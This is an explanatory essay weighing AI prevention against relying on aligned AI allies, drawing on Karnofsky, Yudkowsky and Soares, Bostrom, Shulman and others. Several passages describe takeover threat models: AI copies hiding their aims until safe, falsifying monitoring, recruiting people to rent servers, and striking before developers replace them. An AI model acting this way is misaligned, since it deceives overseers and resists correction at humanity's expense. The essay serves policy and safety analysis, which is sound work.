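# Preventing Dangerous AI or Relying on Aligned AI for Protection

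## What are the two strategies, and what must each achieve?

People who fear that an advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could escape human control disagree about how to guard against it. Some favour prevention, using voluntary restraint, law, treaties or sabotage to keep anyone from building such a system. Others expect to build advanced AI that does what its operators want, and to rely on it to detect, block or defeat AI that does not. The researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are prominent advocates of prevention, and want nobody to build superhuman AI with present methods. The computer scientist Yann LeCun, who thinks the danger is much smaller than they do, has described the second strategy in its simplest form, as good AI stopping bad AI.

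The two strategies conflict. Relying on an aligned AI for protection requires someone to build a powerful AI, which is the step that advocates of prevention consider dangerous.

### The basic terms

On the podcast AXRP (2021), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano called a system "intent aligned" if it is trying to do what people want it to do, and misaligned if it is not. "Trying" here means that the system's behaviour steers towards an outcome, and doesn't imply feelings. A misaligned AI pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. Because intent alignment doesn't cover skill, an intent-aligned AI can still misread an instruction, book the wrong train, or unintentionally build a misaligned successor. An AI relied on for protection must reliably try to do what the people responsible for it want.

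Suppose a subscription company sets an AI to raise its revenue. The system finds that fewer customers leave when the cancellation page is hard to find, so it hides the page, and revenue goes up. The managers, who wanted money from satisfied customers, would be appalled if they looked. *Argument for AI x-risk from effective malign agents*, AI Impacts' summary of the standard risk argument, gives a similar example on a larger scale. A very capable system whose only objective is company revenue could be valuable to the company for a time, while it gathered money and power with no regard for ethics beyond "laws that are still too expensive to break".

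*Takeover-level AI*, a term used in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* (otto.barten and Martin, 2025), is AI capable enough to take control from humanity if it tried. A *superintelligence* far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work. Takeover-level AI might well arrive before superintelligence, for reasons discussed below. An *aligned ally* is an intent-aligned AI that people use for protection against a misaligned or hostile one. The definition includes hostile AI as well as misaligned AI because an AI can perfectly obey an owner who wants to seize power.

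### Why there are two sides and not three

Few of those who take the danger seriously rely on a third strategy, which is to let companies build what they like and switch off any system that turns against people. One reason is an argument about numbers that Holden Karnofsky made in 2022 in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes.

Karnofsky assumed an AI about as able as a person working remotely from a computer, rather than a superintelligent one. Creating such a system, which is called training and happens once, takes far more computing than running it. He adapted rough figures from a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra and supposed that the first such system would arrive around 2036, need about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations to train, and need about 10¹⁴ operations a second to run. The computing used for training would therefore be enough to run one copy for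 10¹⁶ seconds, or roughly 300 million years. Whoever trained the system could instead use that amount of computing to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is more than a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces, including reserves, and between 5 and 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The number could then grow, because the copies could earn money to rent more hardware and do research on running more copies per machine.

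Karnofsky thought an off switch would make things harder for the AIs but wouldn't save anyone. The copies could behave well until they had somewhere safe to operate, much as people planning a revolution avoid isolated attacks that are bound to fail. They might use payment, deception or threats to get people to rent servers for them under those people's names, or falsify what a company sees when it monitors its own machines. Once they held enough property and equipment, it would be too late to shut them down.

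Karnofsky's figures are an older forecast. They assume a single system that arrives all at once and costs a tenth of Cotra's central estimate to run. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, the AI developer where Karnofsky now works, gives a newer forecast in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He expects that the hardware used to train a powerful model could run millions of copies of it at 10 to 100 times human speed, on clusters of the size projected for about 2027. A million copies at ten times human speed would do the work of ten million people, and several million at a hundred times human speed would do the work of several hundred million, which matches Karnofsky's figure. Amodei adds that the physical world may respond too slowly for the copies to use all that speed.

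A large population of AIs would also not necessarily defeat humanity. Karnofsky assumed that the AIs were hostile and coordinated with each other, and left the reasons for both to later essays. AI Impacts lists several places where arguments of this type may fail. Intelligence is only one of the things that help in gaining power, and AI systems may lack the others. People may already be near the ceiling in some tasks, so a more intelligent opponent would gain little. The strongest objection, and the most relevant to this dispute, is that AIs should be compared with people who have the best available technology, including other AI systems. Karnofsky answered that a balance of power between many AIs is not reassuring if the AIs side with each other, including those that people are trying to use for help. He and his critics therefore disagree less than it seems, since his argument is about people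 with no AI on their side.

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, the RAND researcher Vermeer (2025) examined three measures that the United States might take alone, at short notice and with global reach, against a misaligned system that had already spread around the world. The first is to detonate nuclear weapons high above the ground, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics below. A single detonation produces a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take around 150 of them. Buildings might shield the computers inside, other nuclear powers would see what looked like a first strike, and people would lose the electricity and communications they needed to keep fighting. The second is to shut down the Internet, which is difficult because the network has redundancy, and which would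 cripple essential services. The third is to use a specialised AI to hunt the rogue one, but this is speculative, and the specialised AI might itself escape control.

Vermeer concluded that existing technical tools are unlikely to be reliable and that preventing the situation is paramount. He deliberately left out local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre, so his conclusion applies to a system that has already spread. It does not rule out catching one early. In an opinion article of the same year, *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, he argued that extinction would be hard for an AI to bring about. But people can survive and still lose control of their future, which the third position must also prevent.

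His last option is already a small version of the aligned ally. People who begin by trusting ordinary countermeasures tend to end up relying on such an ally or deciding that nobody should build the dangerous system. The forum post *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* presents the same two options. Either aligned AIs fight for control as hard as the rogue ones, so that the outcome depends on how many there are of each, or people continue to exercise restraint and take as much time as they need at every step.

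### Three moments at which people can act

*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) distinguishes three kinds of defence. Prevention keeps a catastrophe from starting, response stops it before it becomes global, and resilience lets some people survive even a global one. For AI, it helps to divide the timeline by what the dangerous system is doing.

Before a dangerous AI exists, prevention only requires stopping the people who want to build it, which can be done without an advanced AI. Otto.barten and Martin note that governments could block AI projects fairly easily at this stage if they had political support, which they lacked in 2025.

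The system then exists for a period without having acted against anyone. It may be in a laboratory or already doing useful work across the economy. Otto.barten and Martin describe two ways this could go. The AI might conceal its aims for a long time while companies and governments come to depend on it, or it might strike from inside the laboratory, perhaps with a poor chance of success, because it expects its developers to replace it soon. People might therefore have years to find the problem or almost no time, and they would not know which. Detection is currently weak. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) report in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* that it relies largely on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little independent checking, and that a model may behave differently in a test than in use.

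After the system acts, somebody has to work out what is happening. RAND's *Infinite Potential* (2025) describes an exercise in which participants played senior US security officials during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of their main needs was to identify the attacker, because the international response depended on it. Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response, and they warn that containment may fail if the system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it. This last period ends with the takeover, after which, by definition, nobody can stop the AI. An aligned AI ally could delay or prevent the takeover.

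Prevention means stopping a dangerous AI from being built. If one is built anyway, an aligned AI could inspect other systems and repair weak software before an attack, and fight the attack once it began. The exception is the pivotal act, in which people use a powerful aligned AI once, as a means of prevention, to stop anyone from building a dangerous one.

### What prevention must achieve

Prevention has to stop every developer capable of building a dangerous system, because a single exception could defeat it. Keeping the number of advanced AIs small is not enough either. Karnofsky considered a cautious world that gives human-level AI only a small fraction of the available computing power, and he thought it would still be exposed. He described the spare computers with a phrase from the researcher Carl Shulman, "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". A single system that escaped by hacking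 could make a few copies of itself, find human accomplices, earn money and rent more computers, and from outside this might look like an ordinary trading firm.

Prevention also has to hold for as long as the danger lasts, and small annual risks add up. Nobody knows the real rate, but if a ban had a 1 percent chance of failing each year, the chance of at least one failure would be about 10 percent over a decade and about 40 percent over fifty years. A pause that lasts only until researchers can align powerful systems is a much smaller undertaking than a permanent ban, provided the research succeeds.

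### What an aligned ally must achieve

An ally has to meet four conditions, and failing any one of them is enough to lose.

An AI relied on for protection must be ready in time. The methods and hardware used to build it can also produce a dangerous AI, and it would be useless after a successful takeover. It must also be strong enough to block every route to control that the dangerous AI could complete, though it need not outperform that AI at everything. And it must be aligned, not just appear to be. Otherwise, its builders will have given an AI capable of takeover access to the systems it was supposed to protect.

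Aligning the ally does not align anyone else's AI. The essay *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* points out that even if alignment were solved, a criminal, a rogue state or a company bent on taking over could still use an obedient AI dangerously. A defence that worked at the moment of attack would protect against all of these. This is an attraction of the strategy, but it requires an ally that can beat obedient AIs as well as misaligned ones.

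The fourth condition is permission to act, which discussions of friendly AI often omit. An intent-aligned AI answers to people who are themselves bound by law. Otto.barten and Martin consider what an AI could do in the role of each kind of organisation that already fights human adversaries. An AI security company could protect little beyond its clients' servers. An AI police force would have wider powers, but only within its own state and only after an attacker had broken a law, so it might never have grounds to intervene against a system that gained control by persuasion alone. An AI army or secret service could act abroad, at the risk of war. An AI that took over the functions of a state would have the most freedom to act, but it would also be the most dangerous if people had misjudged it.

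The owner of a dangerous AI may also get in the way. A company that loses control of its AI will presumably welcome help. But if the company wants the takeover, or doesn't believe its system is a threat, the aligned AI has to act against the company's property without consent. A misaligned AI can also break into servers and spend stolen money. The lawful side benefits from public trust, cooperation from the authorities, and open access to money and staff, but otto.barten and Martin leave it uncertain which side gains more. Looser rules for defensive AI would reduce the disadvantage of obeying the law, but would give more freedom to a system whose alignment is in question.

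### The questions on which the choice turns

Much depends on the capability lead, meaning how far the ally or its developer is ahead of the nearest dangerous system, in time or in measured ability. A lead of several years could give people time to repair much of the world's software, but after a few weeks they might still not have agreed on who has the authority to begin. A given lead is less useful where attacks require few resources, so the offence-defence balance also matters. This is the amount of resources a defender needs to counter a given amount used by an attacker.

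Both strategies depend partly on how reliable alignment is. If developers could establish that a powerful system was aligned, they would have a candidate for the ally and less reason to forbid building it. If they can't tell a loyal system from one that is waiting for a chance to act against people, trying to build the ally might cause the disaster that prevention is meant to avoid. Several systems from different companies might also each pass inspection and still cooperate against people at a critical moment, and Karnofsky's scenario depends on something like this.

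Prevention is possible only if it can be enforced. Someone would have to find and stop every project capable of building a dangerous system, including those run by governments.

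## Why might avoiding the situation be the only safe course?

Yudkowsky and Soares make the best-known case for prevention in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods and an understanding of AI similar to today's. Their argument does not rule out building one later, once methods and understanding have improved. The philosopher Nick Bostrom notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that they want a treaty of unlimited duration, yet seem to favour eventually building superintelligence with the help of people genetically engineered for exceptional intelligence.

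### The argument of Yudkowsky and Soares

The argument begins with how developers make an AI system. Programmers write ordinary software as instructions, so they can usually trace an error to a line of code. The developers of a modern AI instead write a training procedure, which adjusts billions of numbers until the system's output scores well. They can read every number without knowing what it contributes. Yudkowsky and Soares say that people grow these systems rather than design them. The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) makes the same point in *Keep the Future Human*. In the chapter *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* he adds that developers can make a more capable AI without understanding AI any better, whereas a new aeroplane implies a better understanding of flight.

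Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody can yet choose an AI's aims, because training rewards behaviour, and many different aims produce the same good behaviour during training. They mainly compare training to evolution, which favoured ancestors who left many descendants. It produced people who like sweet food and sex, and who invented calorie-free sweeteners and contraception once they could. Nobody watching those ancestors could have told these likings apart from a desire for descendants, because in their surroundings sweet food was nourishing and sex led to children. An AI trained to be helpful might similarly end up with aims that match helpfulness only under the conditions of its training. Aguirre compares such an AI to a psychopath who knows what other people consider right and acts accordingly when it suits him.

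The next premise is that a superintelligence with the wrong aims would win against humanity. It could act against people without hating them, because more energy, materials and computing power are useful for almost any aim, and people use those things too and might build a competing AI. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that they can't describe how it would win, but a beginner can be confident of losing to a strong chess program without knowing which moves will beat him.

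Finally, if alignment fails in a system that could take over, there may be nobody left in a position to correct it. Engineers usually make things reliable by letting early versions fail and fixing the cause. This works for AI as long as the system is too weak to take over. After that, alignment methods have to work the first time, on a system more capable than any the developers have tested them on. No test can fully reproduce the situation either, since the system now has a real chance of taking over. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to space probes, which engineers can test on the ground but mostly can't repair after launch.

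One objection is that progress may be gradual, in which case weaker systems might try to take over and fail, and people would learn from each attempt. This would give more warning, but there would still be a first system able to take over, and its builders would be relying on lessons from weaker ones. How serious this problem is depends on how much that system differs from the weaker ones, which nobody can measure in advance.

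Amodei objects to this whole style of reasoning because he thinks people who don't build AI systems every day underestimate how often clean-sounding stories about them prove wrong. The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, answers that if Amodei's experience shows why these predictions will fail in humanity's favour, Amodei should give concrete reasons. Amodei's point counts against certainty, but the case for prevention doesn't need certainty. Hardly anyone disputes the premise that developers grow their systems. Someone who gave each of the other three premises an 80 percent chance, assuming the ones before it were true, would still put the chance of disaster at about one half.

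### Which premises an ally would have to break

The ally strategy is compatible with developers growing AI systems rather than designing them. Breeders produced loyal dogs without understanding the canine brain, so people can get good behaviour from something they didn't design. But breeders had thousands of generations to work with and could survive their failures, such as a dog that bit them.

If the AI ally is itself a superintelligence, its builders must be able to choose its aims. Otherwise they have made another dangerous AI, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect that several such AIs would bargain with each other rather than protect people.

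A weaker ally would have to make a different premise false, namely that a misaligned superintelligence would win. A system able to defeat unaided people might fail against people whose ally had repaired their software and was watching their data centres, which would give people their second try.

But the people who build the protective AI must also get its alignment right on the first try, when they give it access to the systems it is meant to protect. The strategy therefore needs an AI weak enough to align with known methods but strong enough to help against a more capable AI. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that such an AI exists. If it does, their argument doesn't show that prevention is the only safe course.

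### Barten's argument: other people's AI

Otto Barten, who co-wrote the analysis of AI police forces and AI armies described above, made a separate argument in 2023 that would apply even if alignment turned out to be easy.

Barten began from the requirement that nobody ever builds a misaligned AI capable of takeover. One developer's success at alignment isn't enough, since another developer can still be careless or malicious. A pivotal act could meet the requirement; the standard example is an aligned AI that destroys all the world's graphics processors, the chips on which AI runs. Barten observed that the leading companies did not appear to be planning such an act. Without one, governments would have to keep powerful AI away from everyone they didn't trust with it, so regulation would be necessary even if alignment were solved.

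Barten then extended the rule. If governments can deny dangerous AI to nearly everyone, they can use the same controls to deny it to the leading companies too. If they can maintain those controls, humanity survives without anyone solving alignment. Alignment might still be worth having for the wealth it would bring, but he thought that people trying to prevent extinction should work on regulation.

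The conclusion assumes that an aligned AI cannot stop misaligned ones that other people build later. If it can, aligning one AI reduces the danger to everyone, and a dependable one might even make the regulation unnecessary. Further on, Barten acknowledged this by listing successful defence by aligned AI as a possible third solution, though he bet that attackers would have the advantage. One reader disputed the premise, replying that even a single aligned AI could help people find and stop dangerous ones.

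Barten also understated how hard the last extension would be. A partial ban would exempt the richest developers, whose governments are the strongest. They might welcome a rule that stops latecomers, because it protects their lead, but resist the same rule when it applies to them. Until they accept it, survival depends on whether their systems are aligned.

Aguirre doubts that aligned AI would keep people safe, whether or not attack is easier than defence. In a note to *Keep the Future Human*, he grants that good AI could perhaps contain dangerous AI, but only if people gave it enormous authority, and they would lose control that way instead. He also argues that a country that built an obedient and very powerful AI first would have to stop the rest from catching up, or the race would continue. Its rivals, some of them with nuclear weapons, could foresee this and would have strong reason to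 steal or destroy the system beforehand. Building an AI for protection might therefore provoke a war even if the AI were perfectly aligned.

### Aguirre's narrower ban

As Bostrom describes it, Yudkowsky and Soares want a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. Aguirre would prohibit much less. He reads "AGI", which usually stands for artificial general intelligence, as autonomy (the ability to act independently), generality (breadth of scope) and intelligence (competence at mental tasks). He thinks the worst dangers come from systems that combine all three at or above the level of the most capable people, and from the superintelligence that such systems would lead to.

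Systems that lack autonomy, generality or high capability could still be allowed. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow. A personal assistant can be general and autonomous if its abilities are modest, and a system can be general and highly capable if it answers questions and can do little on its own. Aguirre calls the permitted systems Tool AI and expects them to transform medicine and speed up science. A later chapter, *Engineering the future*, recommends building many of them.

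Aguirre proposes different measures to prevent superintelligence and AGI. For superintelligence, he proposes hard limits on the amount of computing used to train a system and on the speed at which it may run. Governments could enforce these limits through the few companies that make advanced chips, if at least the United States and China had each first decided not to build superintelligence. AGI is harder to define, and limits low enough to rule it out would also rule out many other systems, so he relies first on liability. A developer whose system combined all three properties would be strictly liable for any harm, without proof of fault, and its executives could sometimes face criminal charges. Developers who left out one property, or could guarantee that it was manageable, would face the ordinary rules. Governments would add risk-based licensing once they had time to set it up.

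Aguirre concedes that limits on computing will become less effective over time. In image recognition, the computing needed for a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of about 2.5 each year. At that rate, a system would need only about a hundredth as much after five years, so regulators would have to keep lowering the limit. Limits on autonomy are also hard to maintain. A developer can turn a passive, general system into an agent by adding software that feeds its answers back to it and carries out the actions it proposes.

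Aguirre's proposal conflicts directly with the ally strategy. An ally that has to respond to an intelligent attacker within seconds, on any kind of system, would need to be autonomous, general and highly capable, which is the combination he would ban. He would still let security services use AI tools for defence, with people making the decisions, and he leaves open whether humanity will one day choose to build more independent systems.

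### What delay costs

Prevention gives up whatever good the forbidden AI would have done. Bostrom says about 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, and he expects an aligned superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths. He compares building one to a dangerous operation on a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease. He rejects the usual comparison with Russian roulette because the roulette player could stay healthy by not playing.

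Bostrom's simplest model compares how long people alive today would live on average if somebody launched a superintelligence now and if nobody ever did. Without it, they have about 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, Bostrom assumes that medicine will hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. If *x* is the probability of failure, launching is better when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, so people should accept any risk below 97 percent. This limit depends heavily on the assumed benefit. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 percent.

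The choice is rarely between now and never, so Bostrom lets safety research reduce the risk over time. Each year of waiting then makes the launch safer, but some people die who would otherwise have lived to benefit. If *m₀* is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), *m₁* the rate after a success (1/1,400), and *λ* the rate at which research reduces the risk, it follows from his assumptions that the best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to

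(*m₀* − *m₁*) / (*λ* + *m₀*).

At that point the gain from waiting slightly longer equals the loss. If research achieves nothing, *λ* is zero and the answer is again 97 percent. If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, *λ* is about 0.105 and people should launch at a risk of about 19 percent. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these waiting times:

| Share of the risk removed each year | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
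|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | none | none | none | none |
| 1% | none | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | none | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long waits make sense only when the risk starts high and research reduces it slowly but steadily. Even at an initial risk of 99 percent, which is close to what Yudkowsky and Soares believe, the best wait in the model is about 16 years if research removes a tenth of the risk each year. If research makes no progress, never launching is best in the model.

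Other assumptions change the results considerably. If the initial risk is 50 percent and safety doesn't improve, people should launch immediately, but if they value each future year 3 percent less than the one before, they should never launch. Bostrom also considers a case in which life after a successful launch is twice as good and people are moderately averse to risk. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth of its remaining value each year, they would wait 8.4 years and launch with a 20.6 percent chance of killing everyone.

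In a more detailed version, Bostrom separates the time before AGI exists from a pause between building it and releasing it. He expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI is built, because researchers can then study the system and use its help. He assumes that the risk falls by 70 percent a year for the first few months, by 25 percent a year for the following year, and more slowly after that. Under these assumptions, the best pause ranges from nothing to about six years and is often a little over one year. He summarizes his view as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach AGI quickly and then take more time before releasing it.

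Bostrom adds that trying to pause could do harm. Development might move to less cooperative countries or into secret military programmes. Chips and algorithms might keep improving, so AI would advance abruptly when the pause ended. A temporary ban might also become permanent, or require oppressive enforcement. He therefore says that the model alone doesn't support any particular policy.

### Replies to Bostrom

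The model's death rate overstates the harm of short delays. It assumes a 1-in-40 chance of dying each year, which would mean about 200 million deaths annually among some 8 billion people, more than three times the actual number. Most people alive are too young to face that chance of dying. If research removes a tenth of the AI risk each year, the formula with the actual death rate implies that people should wait until that risk has fallen to about 6 percent, rather than 19. The correction matters less for long delays, because the people now alive would be older by then.

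Most published objections concern whose interests the model counts. Bostrom includes only people who exist now and leaves future generations to a later analysis. Haggstrom finds this remarkable because Bostrom's earlier work helped found longtermism, the view that the welfare of the vast number of people who may live in the far future matters greatly. Bostrom argued in 2003 that, from that perspective, very long delays can be worthwhile if they make extinction less likely. Counting future people doesn't remove every reason to hurry, since other catastrophes could strike during the wait. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighed the risk from AI against these other dangers and was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

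In the LessWrong forum comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the alignment researcher Jan Kulveit objected that the model misrepresents existing people as well, because they want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end, which a count of healthy years leaves out. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, argued that by the model's reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's survival on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that he was working out the consequences of one moral view without endorsing it as the whole truth. He added that governments already behave more as if they cared about present citizens than about all possible future people. Another participant cited a survey in which people did not consider extinction uniquely bad when asked directly.

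Kulveit also predicted that people would quote the paper as a general argument for speed, despite its qualifications. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, headed his summary of the paper in *Import AI 445* with the words "so we should go for it", though he mentioned the case for slowing down at the end.

Haggstrom's other complaint is that Bostrom never mentions consent. A heart patient decides whether to have the operation, but a developer who launches a superintelligence decides for everyone. Haggstrom thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree first. Bostrom answered a similar point from Kulveit by saying that an analysis of the trade-offs can inform a decision no matter who makes it. This is true, but it means the model can't justify a company taking the risk on other people's behalf.

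Delay would also do less harm if people could save lives in other ways. One participant proposed cryonics, the preservation of bodies at very low temperature in the hope of reviving them later. Bostrom agreed that progress in cryonics or in medicine against ageing would justify a longer wait. In the paper he considers a 90 percent fall in the rate of age-related decline within five years, and says that it might then be reasonable to put off AGI for 50 years. If Aguirre is right about what Tool AI can do for medicine, medical progress under his ban would make the ban less harmful to keep in force. Bostrom is less hopeful about the near term, because new treatments need long clinical trials and then take years to reach most of the world.

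The two sides also disagree about when to stop development. Bostrom would prefer to pause once a system capable of AGI exists, because he expects research to be most productive then. Yudkowsky and Soares would consider that too late, because a misaligned system under study might deceive the researchers or escape. The pause might also be short. Bostrom notes that the leading developers are at most a few months apart, so a company that paused alone would have only that long before a competitor caught up.

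## How would an aligned AI protect people, and how far ahead must it be?

People who would rely on aligned AI for protection disagree about how this would work. Some imagine many AI systems of roughly equal ability, in which the well-behaved majority restrains the rest. Others imagine that one aligned AI, or the people using it, will get so far ahead that nobody who starts later can threaten them. The aligned AI would need a much larger lead in the second case than in the first.

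### Many AIs against a few

*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes a May 2015 email in which Sam Altman told Elon Musk he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. Altman thought the answer was "almost definitely not", so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested a project whose technology would belong to the world through a non-profit organisation.

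That December, Altman, Musk and others launched OpenAI. Its announcement (OpenAI, 2015) described AI as "an extension of individual human wills" that should be spread as broadly and evenly as possible. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced the text the same day with the wording "as is possible safely", but OpenAI's page no longer includes the word "safely".

The journalist Steven Levy asked OpenAI's founders whether their work would help a Dr. Evil who used it. Altman answered that most humans are good and can together contain the bad ones, and he thought that "many, many AIs, will work to stop the occasional bad actors" in the same way. He was more afraid of a single AI far more powerful than anything else, because nothing could counteract it if it went wrong or if Dr. Evil got hold of it. Six days after OpenAI's launch, the blogger Scott Alexander quoted this exchange in *Should AI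 Be Open?* (2015), an essay attacking the company's plan.

Altman's balance of power works only if no AI is far ahead of the others and owners can control their AIs. Alexander doubted both. He suggested worrying less about Dr. Evil than about Dr. Amoral, a developer who means no harm but won't spend time on safety. Dr. Amoral is racing Dr. Good, who tests his AI until he is confident in it. Testing is slow, so Dr. Amoral wins any fair race. Alexander had hoped that the best researchers would all join Dr. Good and give him an advantage, but publishing the research gives that advantage away. If Dr. Good works out how to build a superintelligence and wisely waits, Dr. Amoral can download the plans and run them, so the most careless person with enough hardware determines when it is built.

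Alexander accepted that OpenAI's plan made sense if AI improved slowly and people could easily control it. Many systems would then be at about the same level, and their owners could adjust them until they cooperated. He feared a *hard takeoff*, in which AI goes from weak to superhuman within weeks. Evolution took about twenty million years to get from horned cattle to hominids with spears, but only some tens of thousands more to reach people with nuclear weapons. He suspected that much of the human advantage came from larger brains rather than new kinds of brain. If so, developers who had matched a cow's intelligence might only have to simulate more neurons to match a human's. In a hard takeoff, giving everyone an AI would not create a balance, because the first system that nobody could control would arrive almost immediately after the first useful one.

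Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, accepted part of this argument in an email that Willison (2024) quotes. He wrote that if takeoff was hard, and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with a lot of hardware. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that it could share the benefits without sharing the science.

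The computer scientist Bill Hibbard replied to Alexander in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, which defended openness. He argued that intelligence depends on knowledge as well as computing, and that an AI needs time to gain knowledge by interacting with the world. He also argued that an early human-level AI would use so many resources that its owners could hardly hide it. Governments could use other AIs to help find secret projects, and then stop them. This gave the good AIs a more definite job than Altman had, but it also involved a good deal of prevention, since governments would stop the projects.

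Alexander has since softened his objection. In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (August 2026), he explains that he and other critics had expected AI to consist of algorithms that could leak, so that anyone with a copy could become a leading developer. They did not yet know how much computing power the best systems would need. An open-weight model has public trained parameters, so anyone can run and alter it. Alexander now thinks that people who download such a model can use it but can't push it beyond the current frontier. Dr. Amoral can still get Dr. Good's last model, but he needs a very large data centre to build the next one.

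### LeCun's argument from numbers and money

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, gave a more economic version of Altman's argument in a June 2023 interview with The Hub, a Canadian news site. The interviewer asked whether AI would empower people who want to do terrible things. LeCun replied that people have had countermeasures against bad actors for as long as they have had technology. He said good people will have the more powerful AI because they are "considerably more numerous and well-funded". He added that AI already does much of the work of removing terrorist propaganda and violent material from social media.

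LeCun is probably right that a criminal gang can't outspend the largest technology companies on a new model. But the gang doesn't have to if it can steal or download a model and pay only to run it. The good side's money is also split among competitors and spent mostly on products, so less is available for defence than the total suggests. And a stronger AI can contain a weaker one only if defending doesn't cost vastly more than attacking. In an online debate reported by VentureBeat, LeCun's fellow Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio compared the open release of powerful AI to handing out dangerous weapons. LeCun rejected the comparison, saying that AI is meant to enhance human intelligence.

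The argument also covers only bad people, not well-funded, well-meaning people who build an AI and then lose control of it. LeCun addressed that problem separately. He expected engineers to start with systems much less intelligent than humans, run them in isolation, and improve them gradually, much as they had made jet engines reliable. He also expected them to give the machines no desire to dominate. If nobody could make the machines safe, he expected people not to build them, just as they had given up on nuclear-powered cars.

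So where alignment fails, LeCun too relies on prevention, though he expects it to be voluntary. He also called the chatbots of 2023 "intrinsically unsafe" and bet that more controllable designs would replace the underlying language models within five years. In 2026, developers still build their leading systems on language models, so by LeCun's own account people cannot yet rely on the good side's more powerful AI.

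### Shulman's resource gap

Carl Shulman has described how a single aligned AI could protect people permanently. He was replying to Barten's claim that one developer's success at alignment does nothing about misaligned AI that someone else builds later. Shulman thought this was false unless the first developer's AI wasn't really aligned.

His mechanism starts with an AI that people can trust to do AI research and to run factories and security forces. The AI improves itself and other technology until its owners reach the technological frontier. It also builds industry using unclaimed resources in space, and the new factories and power plants help build more. When somebody later creates a misaligned AI, that AI may rediscover every technology the aligned AI has, but it still can't win because the aligned AI has far more machines, computers and energy.

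Suppose each side starts with one unit of resources and doubles it every year, but the ally starts three years earlier. When the latecomer starts with 1 unit, the ally has 8. A year later the ally has 16 and the latecomer 2, and a year after that they have 32 and 4. The ratio stays at 8 to 1, while the difference grows from 7 units to 14 to 28. Equal technology doesn't help the latecomer catch up in this example, because it only ensures that both sides grow at the same rate.

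The ratio would not last if the latecomer grew faster than the ally. If it doubled every nine months, it would catch up nine years after it began. It would also catch up if the ally ran out of room to grow, which may be why Shulman included space in the plan. But a misaligned AI that had just escaped might begin with a few rented servers rather than a full unit, which would make the true ratio much larger than 8 to 1.

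Shulman considered how a very rich society could defend itself against the weapons a weaker attacker might use. It could use physical barriers, constant detection and sterilisation against engineered diseases. It could search its software so thoroughly that it would probably find any flaw a poor attacker could find, and it could build extremely secure systems. It could send millions of drones and interceptors against each nuclear weapon. People could also move far into space.

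The hardest case for Shulman's position is a cheap weapon that could destroy a civilisation of any size. His example is vacuum collapse, a hypothetical change in the laws of physics that would spread outwards and destroy everything it reached. He argues that the larger civilisation would discover such a danger first. It could then negotiate a treaty for AIs to enforce, or impose a ban if negotiations failed. His position therefore still depends on prevention in this one case, but the enforcers would be overwhelmingly stronger than anyone who might break the treaty or ban.

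Shulman concluded that if people still have to enforce a ban after someone has built advanced AI, it is almost entirely because alignment has failed. Barten had argued the opposite.

### Barten's objections

Barten replied that Shulman had underestimated the human side of alignment. An aligned AI does what people want, and Barten expected most people to fear an industrial power stronger than they were and deeply alien to them, whatever technology companies said about its values. They would want to restrict it, and an AI aligned with them would have to take that seriously. Even if experts agreed that the expansion was necessary, persuading the public and its leaders could take a long time or be impossible. Barten thought any remotely democratic plan had to include persuading them.

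In the illustration above, each year of debate halves the ratio, so a three-year head start with two years of debate leaves the ally with only twice the latecomer's resources. Shulman himself also raised a legal difficulty. Building in space need not violate any country's territory, but other governments might see it as a breach of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, which bars countries from claiming territory there, unless they had agreed to revise the treaty.

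Shulman answered that people could not simply put off the decision. Industrial growth that fast could soon allow one country to disarm its nuclear rivals without fear of retaliation, and developers could demonstrate this to their governments. Each government would then have to either expand as fast as it could or make deals with its rivals to hold back, and it would need to verify or trust those deals. If the deals failed, every remaining option would look frightening and abrupt. Shulman thought that the desire to get AI first already outweighed the fear of disaster, and he cited hearings in the US Congress and the rejection of the 2023 open letter calling for a pause.

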